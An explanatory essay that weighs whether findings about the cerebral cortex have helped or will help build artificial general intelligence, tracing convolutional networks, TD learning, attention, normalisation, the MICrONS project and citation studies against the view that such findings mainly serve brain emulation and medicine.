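# Would discoveries about the cortex help build artificial general intelligence, or mainly brain emulation and medicine?

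## What does the claim say, and what would count as transfer?

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In people it serves vision, language, reasoning, decision-making and voluntary movement, and neuroscientists have studied its cells and wiring for more than a century. Some researchers expect that work to help engineers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can. Others think discoveries about how the cortex computes will be of little direct use for AGI and will mainly benefit neuroscience itself, medicine and brain emulation. Brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce a brain's behaviour in a computer by simulating its neurons and connections.

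### Two statements in one claim

The sceptics claim both that discoveries about the cortex will do little to help build AGI and that they will mainly benefit brain emulation and medicine. Either claim can be true without the other, and not everyone in the dispute takes a side on both.

Ankit Patel, who works on neuroscience and engineering at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University, holds the whole claim. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) records a workshop talk in which he said that powerful AI no longer needs insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power, and that neuroscientists should aim at knowledge that helps patients. Patel took part in MICrONS, a large project on mouse cortex, and in his slides for the talk, *Neuroscience → AI*, he asks why it did not do more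 for AI. He also narrows the claim in the slides. He has no proof that experiments on the brain cannot help AI, and he objects to expensive experiments, since anyone can test an idea from neuroscience cheaply in software.

Two other sceptics argue only about AI. Gershman (2024) argues in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that neuroscience has inspired AI only loosely, and that ideas have flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, expects the two fields to keep drifting apart, and argues in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* that there is more than one way to make an intelligent system. But he allowed that AI might need neuroscience to reach its next level when Middlebrooks (2025) pressed him in *Dean Buonomano explores the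 concept of time in neuroscience and physics*.

On the other side, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, trace the major leaps in AI to neuroscience and expect more to come. They use "NeuroAI" to mean research that applies either field to the other. They reject the statement about AGI but don't dispute the one about medicine. They want to use computer models based on brain wiring maps as a testbed for robot control and learning, and they think a model of a primate brain, perhaps ten years off, might also have clinical uses in Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. Hassabis et al. (2017) made an earlier case for the same side in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that there are a vast number of possible designs for a general intelligence and probably few that work, so engineers should look closely at the one working example they have.

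Cortical findings might also not help anyone much. Buonomano points out that engineers know every connection in ChatGPT but still don't deeply understand how it works. A complete map of the cortex might leave doctors in the same position.

"Little" and "mostly" are words of degree, so one useful finding would not refute the sceptics, and a run of failures would not prove them right about the next decade. The statement about AGI could be true for two different reasons. The cortex may hold nothing useful that engineers lack, or it may hold something useful but engineers reach AGI another way before anyone finds it. Studying the cortex can show whether it holds anything useful, but not whether engineers will reach AGI first.

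### The cortex and what lies outside it

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on its branches and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to other neurons. The junction where one neuron acts on the next is a synapse. Synapses differ in strength, so the same spike can make one neighbour much more likely to spike and barely affect another. Some synapses make the neighbour less likely to spike. Neuroscientists call changes in these connections plasticity. Zador and colleagues describe synapses that change within seconds, others that need minutes of sustained activity, and others that change only after hours, once the cell has made new proteins. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which.

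The neurons of the cortex lie in six layers, each with its own mix of cell types. In the rough textbook picture, signals from the senses arrive mostly in the fourth layer, the layers above it send signals to other parts of the cortex, and the two deepest layers send output to structures below the cortex. Areas for vision, hearing and planning share much of this arrangement, so neuroscientists thought the cortex might consist of one small circuit repeated many times, with the areas differing mainly in the input they receive.

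Researchers still dispute whether this "canonical" circuit exists. *The atoms of neural computation*, a 2014 article in *Science*, reported no consensus on it after nearly four decades. According to *The Cerebral Cortex*, a primer for AI readers, most researchers once accepted the idea and opinions now vary more, though all sides agree that the cortex has layers and some shared motifs. If one circuit repeats, a single discovery could explain vision, language and planning together, which would make it valuable to engineers. But a finding about hearing may do little to explain planning if each area has its own wiring.

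Modelling the local circuit has also proved easier than understanding it. Steve Furber leads work on SpiNNaker, a million-processor computer for simulating neurons. In the University of Manchester's *Will Manchester supercomputer reveal insights into mysteries of the brain?* he explains that the models reproduce biological data, but the circuit's function remains partly unknown. He says researchers lack a theory that the models could test.

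Much of the brain is not cortex. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem controls breathing, wakefulness and many reflexes. The striatum helps select among possible actions, and dopamine, a chemical that signals how rewards compare with expectations, adjusts the striatum's synapses. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone follows the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in dividing the whole brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out much like an untrained network and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards.

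Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, fits neither camp. He expects that the cortex's learning algorithms would be good enough to build AGI with, so he hopes researchers work them out late. He wants them to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, because he thinks human social instincts begin there, and he does not want engineers to have a powerful learning machine before they know how to make it care about anyone.

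Whether a success counts as transfer from the cortex also depends on which part of the brain it draws on. The reflex that holds the eyes steady when the head moves takes about 10 milliseconds, which Zador and colleagues note is far too fast for the cortex to be involved. A camera that copied this reflex would be a success for neuroscience but would not count as evidence about the cortex.

### What an artificial network is

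An artificial neural network keeps the outline of this biology and drops nearly all the detail. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are weights that represent the strengths of synapses, b is an offset and y is the unit's output. The idea goes back to a model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. People who study the brain don't think highly of it. The science historian Matthew Cobb, for example, calls the original framework "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

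The weights and offsets are the network's trained parameters. The learning rule is the recipe that sets them. In most current systems the rule takes a measure of error, L, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The last term is how fast the error changes as that weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. A large language model has billions of trained parameters, but its learning rule fits on a line or two. Brains also have trained parameters and learning rules, and researchers can easily study one while hoping to learn about the other. Byrnes warns that a connectome of the cortex mostly records trained parameters and gives only indirect information about the learning that produced them.

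The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, processes a whole stretch of text at once, with each word or word fragment tagged by position. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant each one is to the others and uses those weights to combine their information. After the last layer, the network predicts what comes next.

### One circuit, four projects

One hypothetical but plausible example is a patch of cortex that predicts the next sound in a melody. Buonomano's laboratory kept slices of brain tissue alive in culture to test whether timekeeping is intrinsic to cortical circuits. The researchers stimulated the slices with timed pulses of light, and Middlebrooks reports that populations of neurons learned to predict the timing.

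Suppose the patch has received sounds x₁ to xₜ and predicts xₜ₊₁. When the actual sound arrives, the difference between it and the prediction changes some synapses, and the next prediction is better.

If AGI is defined only by ability, it need not copy any of this. A transformer trained on a large library of recordings meets that standard for melodies if it predicts the next note as well as a listener does.

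Brain-like AGI copies the algorithm of a patch of cortex. Its engineer wants to know what the patch computes and why that is useful, including whether it holds one guess or several, how much past input it uses, and how it responds to unexpected input. The engineer can then write ordinary code for the same job without modeling the neurons. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes illustrates this distinction between the algorithm and the neurons with a circuit of about thirty neurons in crustaceans. Researchers still cannot fully explain the circuit's mechanism, but a programmer can produce the simple rhythm it outputs with one line of code.

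Brain emulation copies the brain's mechanism. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopt a distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the roadmap that set out the project. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

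So a music program that matches the patch's guesses is only a simulation of it. Emulating the patch requires knowing which of its particular neurons connect, how strongly, and how each synapse changes with use. Hormones, signalling chemicals and non-neuronal cells called glia may matter too, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat what is necessary as an open question. Emulation may not require an explanation of what the patch is for. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the goal as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". A good emulation of a human brain would have human abilities and would therefore be AGI in the plain sense. The sceptics' claim therefore has to be about AGI that engineers build by other routes.

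The physician has a patient who, since a stroke, no longer notices wrong notes, and wants to know what has failed and whether a drug, electrical stimulation or practice could restore it. A treatment can work before anyone has a theory of the circuit, though Furber hopes such a theory would help researchers trace malfunctions to structural faults and then look for drugs.

A discovery can be much more useful to some of these people than to others. Suppose an ion channel, a pore in the cell membrane, delays some of the patch's neurons by a few milliseconds. The emulator needs that number, and the physician may need it if a drug acts on the channel, but the AGI engineer can probably ignore it. The engineer would be the most interested if the discovery were instead that the patch maintains several competing guesses at once and weights them by past success.

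### Three grades of transfer

People who say that a brain finding "led to" an advance in AI can mean very different things. Zador and colleagues, for example, connect attention in transformers with the cortical principle that processing must focus selectively on what is relevant. Buonomano objects in The Transmitter that transformer attention scores the relations between pairs of words, which is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by "attention". A shared name, or even a shared idea, doesn't show how much the brain research contributed, so it helps to sort cases into three grades.

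In a direct transfer, engineers build a specific finding about the brain into an AI system, and the system does better than a fair control. The finding must come before the design and be specific enough that a different finding would have led to a different design. A fair control has the same data, computing power, size and amount of tuning, and lacks only the borrowed feature. Researchers often make one by ablation, which means removing a single component and measuring how much performance drops. It would be a direct transfer, for example, if recordings showed that the melody patch tracks a tune at three speeds at once, and engineers then built a music model with three such tracks that made fewer errors than an equally large model without them.

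Loose inspiration is weaker evidence of transfer. Engineers might hear that the brain predicts sounds, decide to train a network on prediction, and then use a transformer and a standard learning rule without drawing further on the brain. The finding may have helped them start, but this doesn't suggest that more detail about the cortex would improve the product, and it is hard to tell whether they would have had the idea anyway.

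In an after-the-fact match, engineers already have a method when neuroscientists find something like it in the brain. Patel gives an example from vision. Researchers first found units that detect a change between fine and coarse detail in an image in artificial networks, and later observed neurons of this kind in the visual cortex of mice. Such a match adds to what neuroscientists know about the brain and may reassure the engineers, but the brain finding did not help to build the network.

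Only direct transfer is strong evidence against the sceptics' claim about AGI. The claim about medicine and emulation should be tested just as strictly, because a laboratory result that "may lead to treatments" is no stronger as evidence than loose inspiration. In medicine, the equivalent of direct transfer is a treatment or diagnosis that depends on a particular cortical finding and works better than existing care. In emulation, it is a measurement or rule without which the model behaves less like the brain it copies.

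By these grades, the two camps disagree less about present practice than they seem to. Zador and colleagues describe the great advances of the past as specific findings that engineers turned into algorithms, which would make them direct transfers if the controls confirmed it. But they also complain that engineers now use neuroscience "at the level of loose metaphor rather than specific mechanism", which is close to what Gershman says about the past. Zador and colleagues blame a shortage of people who know both fields well enough to transfer a mechanism from one to the other, and they think better training would fix this, while the sceptics doubt that there is much to transfer.

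## How much of today's AI came from the study of the cortex?

Histories of AI that credit the brain rely on a short list of examples. Zador, Escola and colleagues call neuroscience an "essential driver" of AI in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), and cite convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and attention. Other writers add the artificial neuron itself, normalisation, dropout and experience replay. The dates of the discoveries and inventions are public, so anyone can check what biologists knew when engineers began each project, and whether that knowledge concerned the cortex.

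### The artificial neuron

By the early 1940s, physiologists knew the basic facts about how neurons combine signals and fire. McCulloch and Pitts reduced these facts to a unit that outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are active and 0 if not, and showed that networks of such units can do logic. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be active, and "or" if it needs only one. None of this is specific to the cortex. Their paper also influenced computing in general. Buonomano notes in The Transmitter that it is the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the modern computer.

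In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that learned from examples by adjusting its connections. The design failed because a single layer of adjustable connections can't learn some very simple distinctions, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969. But engineers kept the idea that a network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and today's language models still work that way.

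This inspiration was loose, though it had enormous consequences. No fact about a particular circuit shaped the design. Deep networks became trainable through backpropagation, a method from mathematics that uses the chain rule of calculus to work backwards through the layers and find how much each weight contributed to the error.

### Convolution, the strongest case

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while they shone light into the animals' eyes. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to light in one small region of the visual field. Light in part of that region excited the cell, and light in the parts beside it inhibited the cell. A cell with a long excitatory strip between two inhibitory ones therefore responds best to a bright line at one place and one angle. Other neurons, called complex cells, also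 responded best to a line at a certain angle, but they still responded when the line's position shifted. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle at slightly different places.

Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron in 1980. Units in one layer detected small local patterns, and each unit in the next layer responded if any detector in its neighbourhood was active. Further pairs of layers did the same with larger patterns. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of this type, now called a convolutional network, to read handwritten digits. With more data and faster processors, convolutional networks became the dominant method in computer vision in the 2010s.

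The central operation is a small grid of weights, called a filter, that slides over the image:

y(i, j) = f( Σ w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b) + c )

Here x is the brightness of the image at each position, w is the filter, c is an offset, and the sum runs over the cells a, b of the grid. A pooling step then replaces several neighbouring y's with their maximum or average, so a small shift of the image changes the result very little.

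The weights w don't depend on i or j, so every position in the image uses the same filter, which engineers call weight sharing. For example, a 5 by 5 filter fits in 784 positions on an image of 32 by 32 pixels. If each of 784 units connected to every pixel, the layer would need 802,816 weights. If each unit connected only to its own 5 by 5 patch, it would need 19,600. With sharing, it needs 25. Hubel and Wiesel found local vision in the cortex, which cuts the number of weights about 41-fold, but they did not find weight sharing, which cuts it another 784-fold.

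Real neurons do not share weights. Each synapse changes according to its own history, and no known mechanism copies its strength to the matching synapse of a cell elsewhere in the cortex. Weight sharing also assumes that cells at different positions are shifted copies of one another, and Gershman went back to the original recordings and found that they contradict this. Some of the cells had flanks of unequal size or shape, and some had only one flank. Receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. Thirty-six cells responded to one eye only and nine to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that receptive fields grow with distance from the centre of gaze. An engineer who copied these data would have given each position its own filters and lost most of the reduction in the number of weights that sharing provides.

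Sharing one filter across an image is probably a harmless shortcut, as a defender of the biological account could argue, because edges look much the same in every part of a scene and separate cells would learn similar filters anyway. But this argument is about images, so an engineer could make it without knowing anything about neurons. Signal processing already had a long tradition of sliding one filter along a signal. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* lists signal processing and gradient-based optimisation beside the visual cortex among the influences on these networks.

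Even so, convolution comes closer to direct transfer from the cortex than any other example on the list. The recordings came first and were specific, and Fukushima's alternating layers would have looked different without the two cell types. But the part that did the most to make the networks practical came from elsewhere, so "partly direct" seems a fair grade.

Accounts that credit the brain also disagree about which findings led to which AI techniques. In their 2026 workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous and colleagues trace max pooling to complex cells, while Buonomano traces it to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. At least one of these links seems to have been noticed only after max pooling was invented.

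### Normalisation and dropout

A neuron in the visual cortex responds less to an edge when its neighbours are also active, roughly as if the circuit divided each response by the activity around it. Neuroscientists had a mathematical model of this by the early 1990s. Batch normalisation, which engineers introduced in 2015, also divides:

normalised x = (x − μ) / σ

But μ and σ are the mean and spread of one unit's values over a batch of different training examples, whereas in the cortex the divisor comes from other cells that respond to the same scene. Batch normalisation was designed to make training faster and more stable, and its likeness to the cortex was noticed only afterwards.

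An earlier form of normalization had a better claim to have come from the study of the brain. AlexNet, the image network that won over computer vision researchers in 2012, included a normalization step that its designers compared to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbors. The step reduced errors slightly. VGG, a leading network from 2014, left it out after tests showed no benefit.

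Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular partners. In The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, a 2024 history of the field, Anthony Zador links it to the occasional misfiring of neurons, while Buonomano links it to synapses that fail to pass on a signal. Such failures are common, and Zador and colleagues mention synapses that transmit only about one signal in ten. But they happen in many parts of the nervous system and never stop, whereas engineers switch dropout off once training ends. The 2014 paper that set out the method in full took its motivation from a theory about the role of sex in evolution. Dropout was at most loosely inspired by the brain, and nothing ties it to the cortex in particular.

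### Reward, dopamine and replay

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, is a way to learn from rewards that arrive late. The system keeps an estimate V of how much reward to expect from each situation, and after every step it computes an error:

δ = r + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is the reward just received and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The system then adds a small fraction of δ to V for the current situation. Suppose a tone always comes shortly before a drop of juice. At first δ is large when the juice arrives, because nothing predicted it. After many repetitions the tone predicts the juice, so δ is large at the tone and close to zero at the juice. If the juice then doesn't come, δ is negative.

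In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that neurons which release dopamine behave much like the error signal in temporal-difference (TD) learning. Richard Sutton had published TD learning in 1988, so the algorithm did not come from that discovery, though people often tell the story that way. It is among the clearest cases in the history of AI of an algorithm being matched to the brain after it was invented.

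Animal behaviour is more likely to have inspired TD learning. Sutton and his collaborator Andrew Barto wanted to explain conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov studied in dogs, as well as to build machines that learn. Gershman compares a paper they published in 1981 with a chapter they published in 1990. Both drew on largely the same animal data, but only the chapter used TD learning, and he concludes that progress came from a clearer understanding of the engineering problem. The comparison does show that the data alone were not enough. It would go a little too far to conclude that they contributed nothing, since they gave Sutton and Barto the puzzle they worked on for a decade.

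Zador and colleagues say that findings about behaviour and neural activity "directly inspired" reinforcement learning. Whether that is true depends partly on how neuroscience is defined. Hassabis et al. include psychology, and therefore conditioning experiments, but those experiments don't support a claim about the cortex. The relevant neural activity is that of dopamine neurons, which are outside the cortex, in the midbrain, and their best-known influence on learning is in the striatum, which is also outside the cortex.

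Experience replay has a similar history. A learning program stores its past experiences and trains on random samples of them, because training on events in the order they happen can make it lose what it learned from earlier ones. Long-Ji Lin described the method in 1992. The best-known recordings of replay in rats, published in 1994, showed cells in the hippocampus repeating patterns in sleep that they had produced while the animal was awake. DeepMind used the method in a program that learned Atari games in 2015. By then its researchers knew the biology well, so the similarity may have encouraged them. The hippocampus is a memory structure outside the neocortex, so replay is weak evidence for or against the value of cortical findings.

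### Attention and the transformer

By 2014 researchers had begun building translation systems from recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a summary as they go. A long sentence did not fit well into one summary, so engineers added attention, which let the network look back at individual words. The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept attention and removed the recurrent part.

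Zador and colleagues say only that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" this work. Fellous and colleagues draw a closer comparison with contextual modulation, in which a cortical neuron's response to a stimulus depends on what surrounds it. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey from a university course, say that the transformer's attention mirrors cortical mechanisms. None of this shows that anyone used the cortex to design the transformer's attention.

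Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, gives a good reason to doubt that engineers copied attention closely from the brain. Neuroscientists still do not understand well how attention works at the level of individual neurons, and engineers could hardly have copied a mechanism that nobody had described. Gros thinks neuroscientists should borrow from the engineers. Research on the brain usually treats the signal that directs attention separately from its effects on sensory areas, while a transformer learns both together. Attention in the brain was at most a loose inspiration for attention in AI, and the transformer as a whole made AI less like the cortex.

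The mathematics shows one difference. Let xᵢ be the list of numbers that stands for word i. The transformer multiplies it by trained weights to get a "query" qᵢ, a "key" kᵢ and a "value" vᵢ, and then computes:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

output(i) = Σ share(i, j) × vⱼ

The number d is the length of the query and key vectors. The shares are the scores after a step that makes them positive and add up to one. Multiplying xᵢ by weights is the ordinary operation of a neural network, but the score multiplies q by k, which are both activity and change with every new input. A neuron can easily add up its weighted inputs. To compute a score, a circuit would have to multiply the activity of one group of cells by that of another, element by element, which Buonomano considers awkward for neurons at best.

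Transformers also handle time differently from the cortex. The cortex holds recent input in circulating activity and in synapses that strengthen or weaken briefly after use. A transformer has no internal activity that carries on between steps. When it writes, it adds each new word to the text and works from the longer text, which serves as its working memory. Its position tags give the order of the words but no durations, so a transformer that predicts melodies needs the length of each note in its input. As Buonomano points out, ChatGPT cannot wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it uses another program. Tissue slices in his laboratory, by contrast, learned the timing of light pulses.

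Fellous and colleagues add that the cortex can reuse the same circuit over time, while an artificial network makes up for its lack of state by adding layers, which takes memory. They also contrast the transformer's dense multiplications with the brain's sparse activity.

Engineers gave up recurrence for practical reasons. During training, the error signal in a recurrent network travels back through every time step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal remains after a hundred steps. If it is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold. Position tags let the transformer process all the words at once, which avoids the problem.

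The transformer, the design behind current language models, improved on its predecessor by removing recurrence, a feature the predecessor shared with the cortex. This is good evidence for the sceptics, but it does not prove that recurrence is useless. Zador and colleagues argue that brains train recurrent circuits efficiently in a way that engineers have not yet found. Engineers are also returning to recurrent designs, partly to save energy, though Buonomano doubts that the new designs resemble biology much more than the transformer does.

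### Which way did the ideas flow?

Gershman argues more broadly that theories usually moved from mathematics and engineering into neuroscience. Claude Shannon's information theory led to models of how the senses compress their input. Physicists' methods for studying large collections of particles led to models of memory, and statistical decision theory led to models of how neurons accumulate evidence before a choice. Neuroscientists later adopted convolutional networks as models of the visual cortex and TD learning as a model of dopamine. Gershman also thinks researchers need a theory before they can find principles in brain data.

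Gershman and his opponents mostly agree about the recent past. Zador and colleagues concede that AI often relies on decades-old findings from neuroscience and that exchange between the fields has become much rarer. They call this a missed opportunity, whereas Gershman's account suggests that AI never took very much from neuroscience.

The best reply to Gershman is in Zador's 2024 essay in The Transmitter. Gershman examines convolution and reinforcement learning closely but sets the artificial neuron aside as a general idea. That idea may be the most important thing AI took from biology. Zador points out that the perceptron disappeared, but its main principle, that synapses are the adjustable part of the system, remained central to AI. For decades many AI researchers preferred rules written by hand, and those who persisted with networks did so in large part because brains are networks. Statisticians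 had adjustable coefficients too, so somebody might have reached the same idea without biology, though it could have taken much longer.

This reply seems right about the history. It gives less support to the hope that new results about the cortex will help to build AGI, because the principle dates from the 1940s, applies to synapses in general and did not require detailed knowledge of any circuit.

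### Counting the breakthroughs

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, estimates how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. An appendix prepared with the AI model Claude sorts 20 innovations by their link to neuroscience. Two have a strong link, five have a weak one and thirteen have none. The memo attributes 20% of breakthroughs over AI's whole history to neuroscience on a generous count, about 5% over the past 15 years, and a negligible share over the past five.

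| Innovation | Does the brain finding concern the cortex? | Grade of transfer | Link in the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | Not specifically | Loose inspiration | Strong |
| Convolutional network | Yes | Partly direct | Strong |
| Batch normalisation | Yes | After-the-fact match | None |
| Dropout | Not specifically | Loose inspiration at most | None |
| TD learning | No | Loose inspiration from psychology; after-the-fact match with dopamine | Weak |
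| Experience replay | No | After-the-fact match | Weak |
| Attention | In part | Loose inspiration at most | Weak |
| Transformer | No | None | None |

The percentages depend heavily on how one counts. Counting only strong links gives neuroscience 2 out of 20, or 10%. Counting weak links fully gives 35%, and counting them as half gives 22.5%, which is close to the memo's figure. Zador would presumably move TD learning to "strong" and dropout to "weak", which would raise the half-credit figure to 27.5%. Counting only the cortex would leave convolution and perhaps half of attention, or 7.5%.

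The choice of entries matters as much as the grades. The list gives Adam, a method for adjusting the size of training steps, the same weight as the neural network, without which most of the other entries would not exist. Its only entry after 2020 is training models on people's ratings of their answers, so the "negligible" result over five years is based on one case. That method is a form of reinforcement learning, and neuroscience would get a small share of the credit for it if the count included influence inherited from older ideas.

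Discoveries about the cortex can take decades to influence AI. Hubel and Wiesel published their first recordings in 1959, and convolutional networks did not dominate computer vision until more than fifty years later. So even if recent work on the cortex has led to few AI breakthroughs, that doesn't show the work is worthless. But discoveries that take that long to apply won't help build AGI if engineers reach it sooner.

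### What papers cite

Citation counts avoid the need to grade inventions by hand, though none of the available studies directly measures the flow from neuroscience to AI. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced references in AI papers from 1950 onward. It found that modern AI research cites mathematics and computer science most, and relies less and less on psychology and cognitive science. For research on language processing, *We are Who We Cite* (2023) reports that 81.8% of citations go to computer science and 42.4% of the rest go to linguistics. That leaves about a tenth of all citations for every other field combined, including neuroscience.

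Neuroscience, meanwhile, is drawing more on AI. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) compares the fields cited by AI-related neuroscience papers with those cited by other neuroscience papers. The two sets had little in common from 1970 to 1987 and have since grown steadily more alike. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, finds that AI and neuroscience are still converging, especially in research on neurodegenerative diseases. These findings fit Gershman's picture, but they measure neuroscientists' use of AI as a tool, not what AI gained from neuroscience.

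Citations also understate older influences. An engineer who uses a convolutional network today has no reason to cite recordings from a cat in 1959, and one who trains a language model will not cite Hebb. The figures are better evidence of what AI researchers read now, and very little of that seems to be about the brain.

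## What happened when cortical findings were deliberately built into AI?

Experiments with fair controls leave less room for argument about who influenced whom than histories and citation counts do, and several groups have run such experiments since 2019. By 2019, the US government had spent several years and a great deal of money on a project meant to give engineers findings worth building into AI.

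### What MICrONS promised

In January 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). The press reported its cost as 100 million dollars. The agency's practical problem was that human analysts can recognise a new kind of object after very few examples, even in a noisy or distorted picture, but software could not.

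IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, a programme page archived in December 2020, promised to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". Participants would record from a piece of cortex and map it, work out how it represents information and learns, and write algorithms based on the same principles. The goals included one-shot learning (learning a category from a single example) and scene parsing (dividing an image into its objects). IARPA aimed for near-human proficiency.

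The neuroscience went extremely well. In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for things like the wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that comes fairly close to that.

All of the data come from one mouse. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine recorded about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex while it watched film clips, sports videos and computer-generated scenes. They shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where a team worked around the clock for 12 days to cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over about six months. At Princeton University, software traced the cells from slice to slice, and people corrected part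 of the result. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Researchers have matched almost 14,000 of the reconstructed neurons to their recorded activity by hand.

### The wiring rule

The best-known result from the combined data is that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to form synapses with each other, which neuroscientists call "like-to-like" connectivity. Earlier studies had found this in small patches of cortex. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) showed that it holds across layers and between visual areas.

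Neighbouring neurons often have similar responses, so similar neurons might connect simply because they are close. To test this, Ding and colleagues took 148 neurons with carefully checked outgoing fibres and compared the cells each one connected to with cells whose branches came within 5 micrometres of the fibre but had no synapse with it. The connected cells' responses were more similar to the neuron's. The researchers also separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Similarity in what neurons respond to predicted synapses even among cells within reach of the fibre, while similarity in where they respond predicted only which cells the fibre passed close to. Cells that shared an input were also more alike than the tendency of similar pairs to connect would predict. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* confirms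 that tendency in 706 connected pairs from the same mouse.

An experiment by Ding and colleagues makes it doubtful that designers would improve a network by imposing a like-to-like rule on it. They trained a plain recurrent network of 1,000 units to classify images, using ordinary gradient descent and no information about the cortex. The network developed like-to-like connections by itself, about as strong as those in the mouse, and also the extra similarity among cells that share an input. Cutting like-to-like connections reduced accuracy more than cutting random connections of the same strength.

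This is a good result for neuroscience because it suggests that the rule does something useful. For AI, the match came after the fact, since such networks already learn the rule when trained in the usual way. The dataset may still hold principles that engineers lack, because people have checked the fibres of only a small fraction of the neurons.

### What MICrONS delivered

IARPA's *MICrONS*, a fact sheet revised in January 2022, lists two results for machine learning. In mid-2019 the programme produced a first proof of concept, in which an algorithm based on findings about the brain beat the best existing methods. By the end of the programme, the research teams had delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that handled noise better in difficult visual scenes. IARPA still lists human-like performance from few examples as something it expects of such algorithms.

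John Ngai, who directs the US government's main brain research programme, was more upbeat in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* (2025). MICrONS began with the question of whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns, and he says that after ten years the answer is closer to "yes". But the achievements he describes are maps, tools and discoveries about cell types. He expects the work to inform AI models in future but gives no example of one it has improved.

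Meanwhile, AI has done a lot for MICrONS. Neural networks traced the cells through the electron microscope images. Researchers also trained a network on the mouse's recorded neural activity, and *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes how they used the network to relate each neuron's behaviour to its anatomy.

IARPA does not identify the algorithm behind its 2019 claim. The most likely candidate comes from *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019), work done with IARPA funding. The method needs only recordings of neural activity, which came from several mice. It does not use the wiring map, which was finished years after the paper appeared.

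### Training a network to see like a mouse

Image networks are known to lose accuracy sharply when an image contains random noise that would hardly trouble a person. They are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone computes a tiny change to the image that makes the network misclassify it. Li and colleagues hoped that a network would be harder to fool if it represented images more as the cortex does.

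They showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs, each for half a second, while recording about 8,000 neurons at once. For every pair of photographs i and j they then calculated how alike the responses were:

S(i, j) = eᵢ · eⱼ

Here eᵢ is the list of all the neurons' responses to photograph i, centred and scaled to length one. A value near 1 means two photographs produced nearly the same pattern of activity, and a value near 0 means the patterns were unrelated. A neuron's response to the same photograph varies considerably between showings, so the researchers first trained a small network to predict each neuron's response and calculated the similarities from its predictions.

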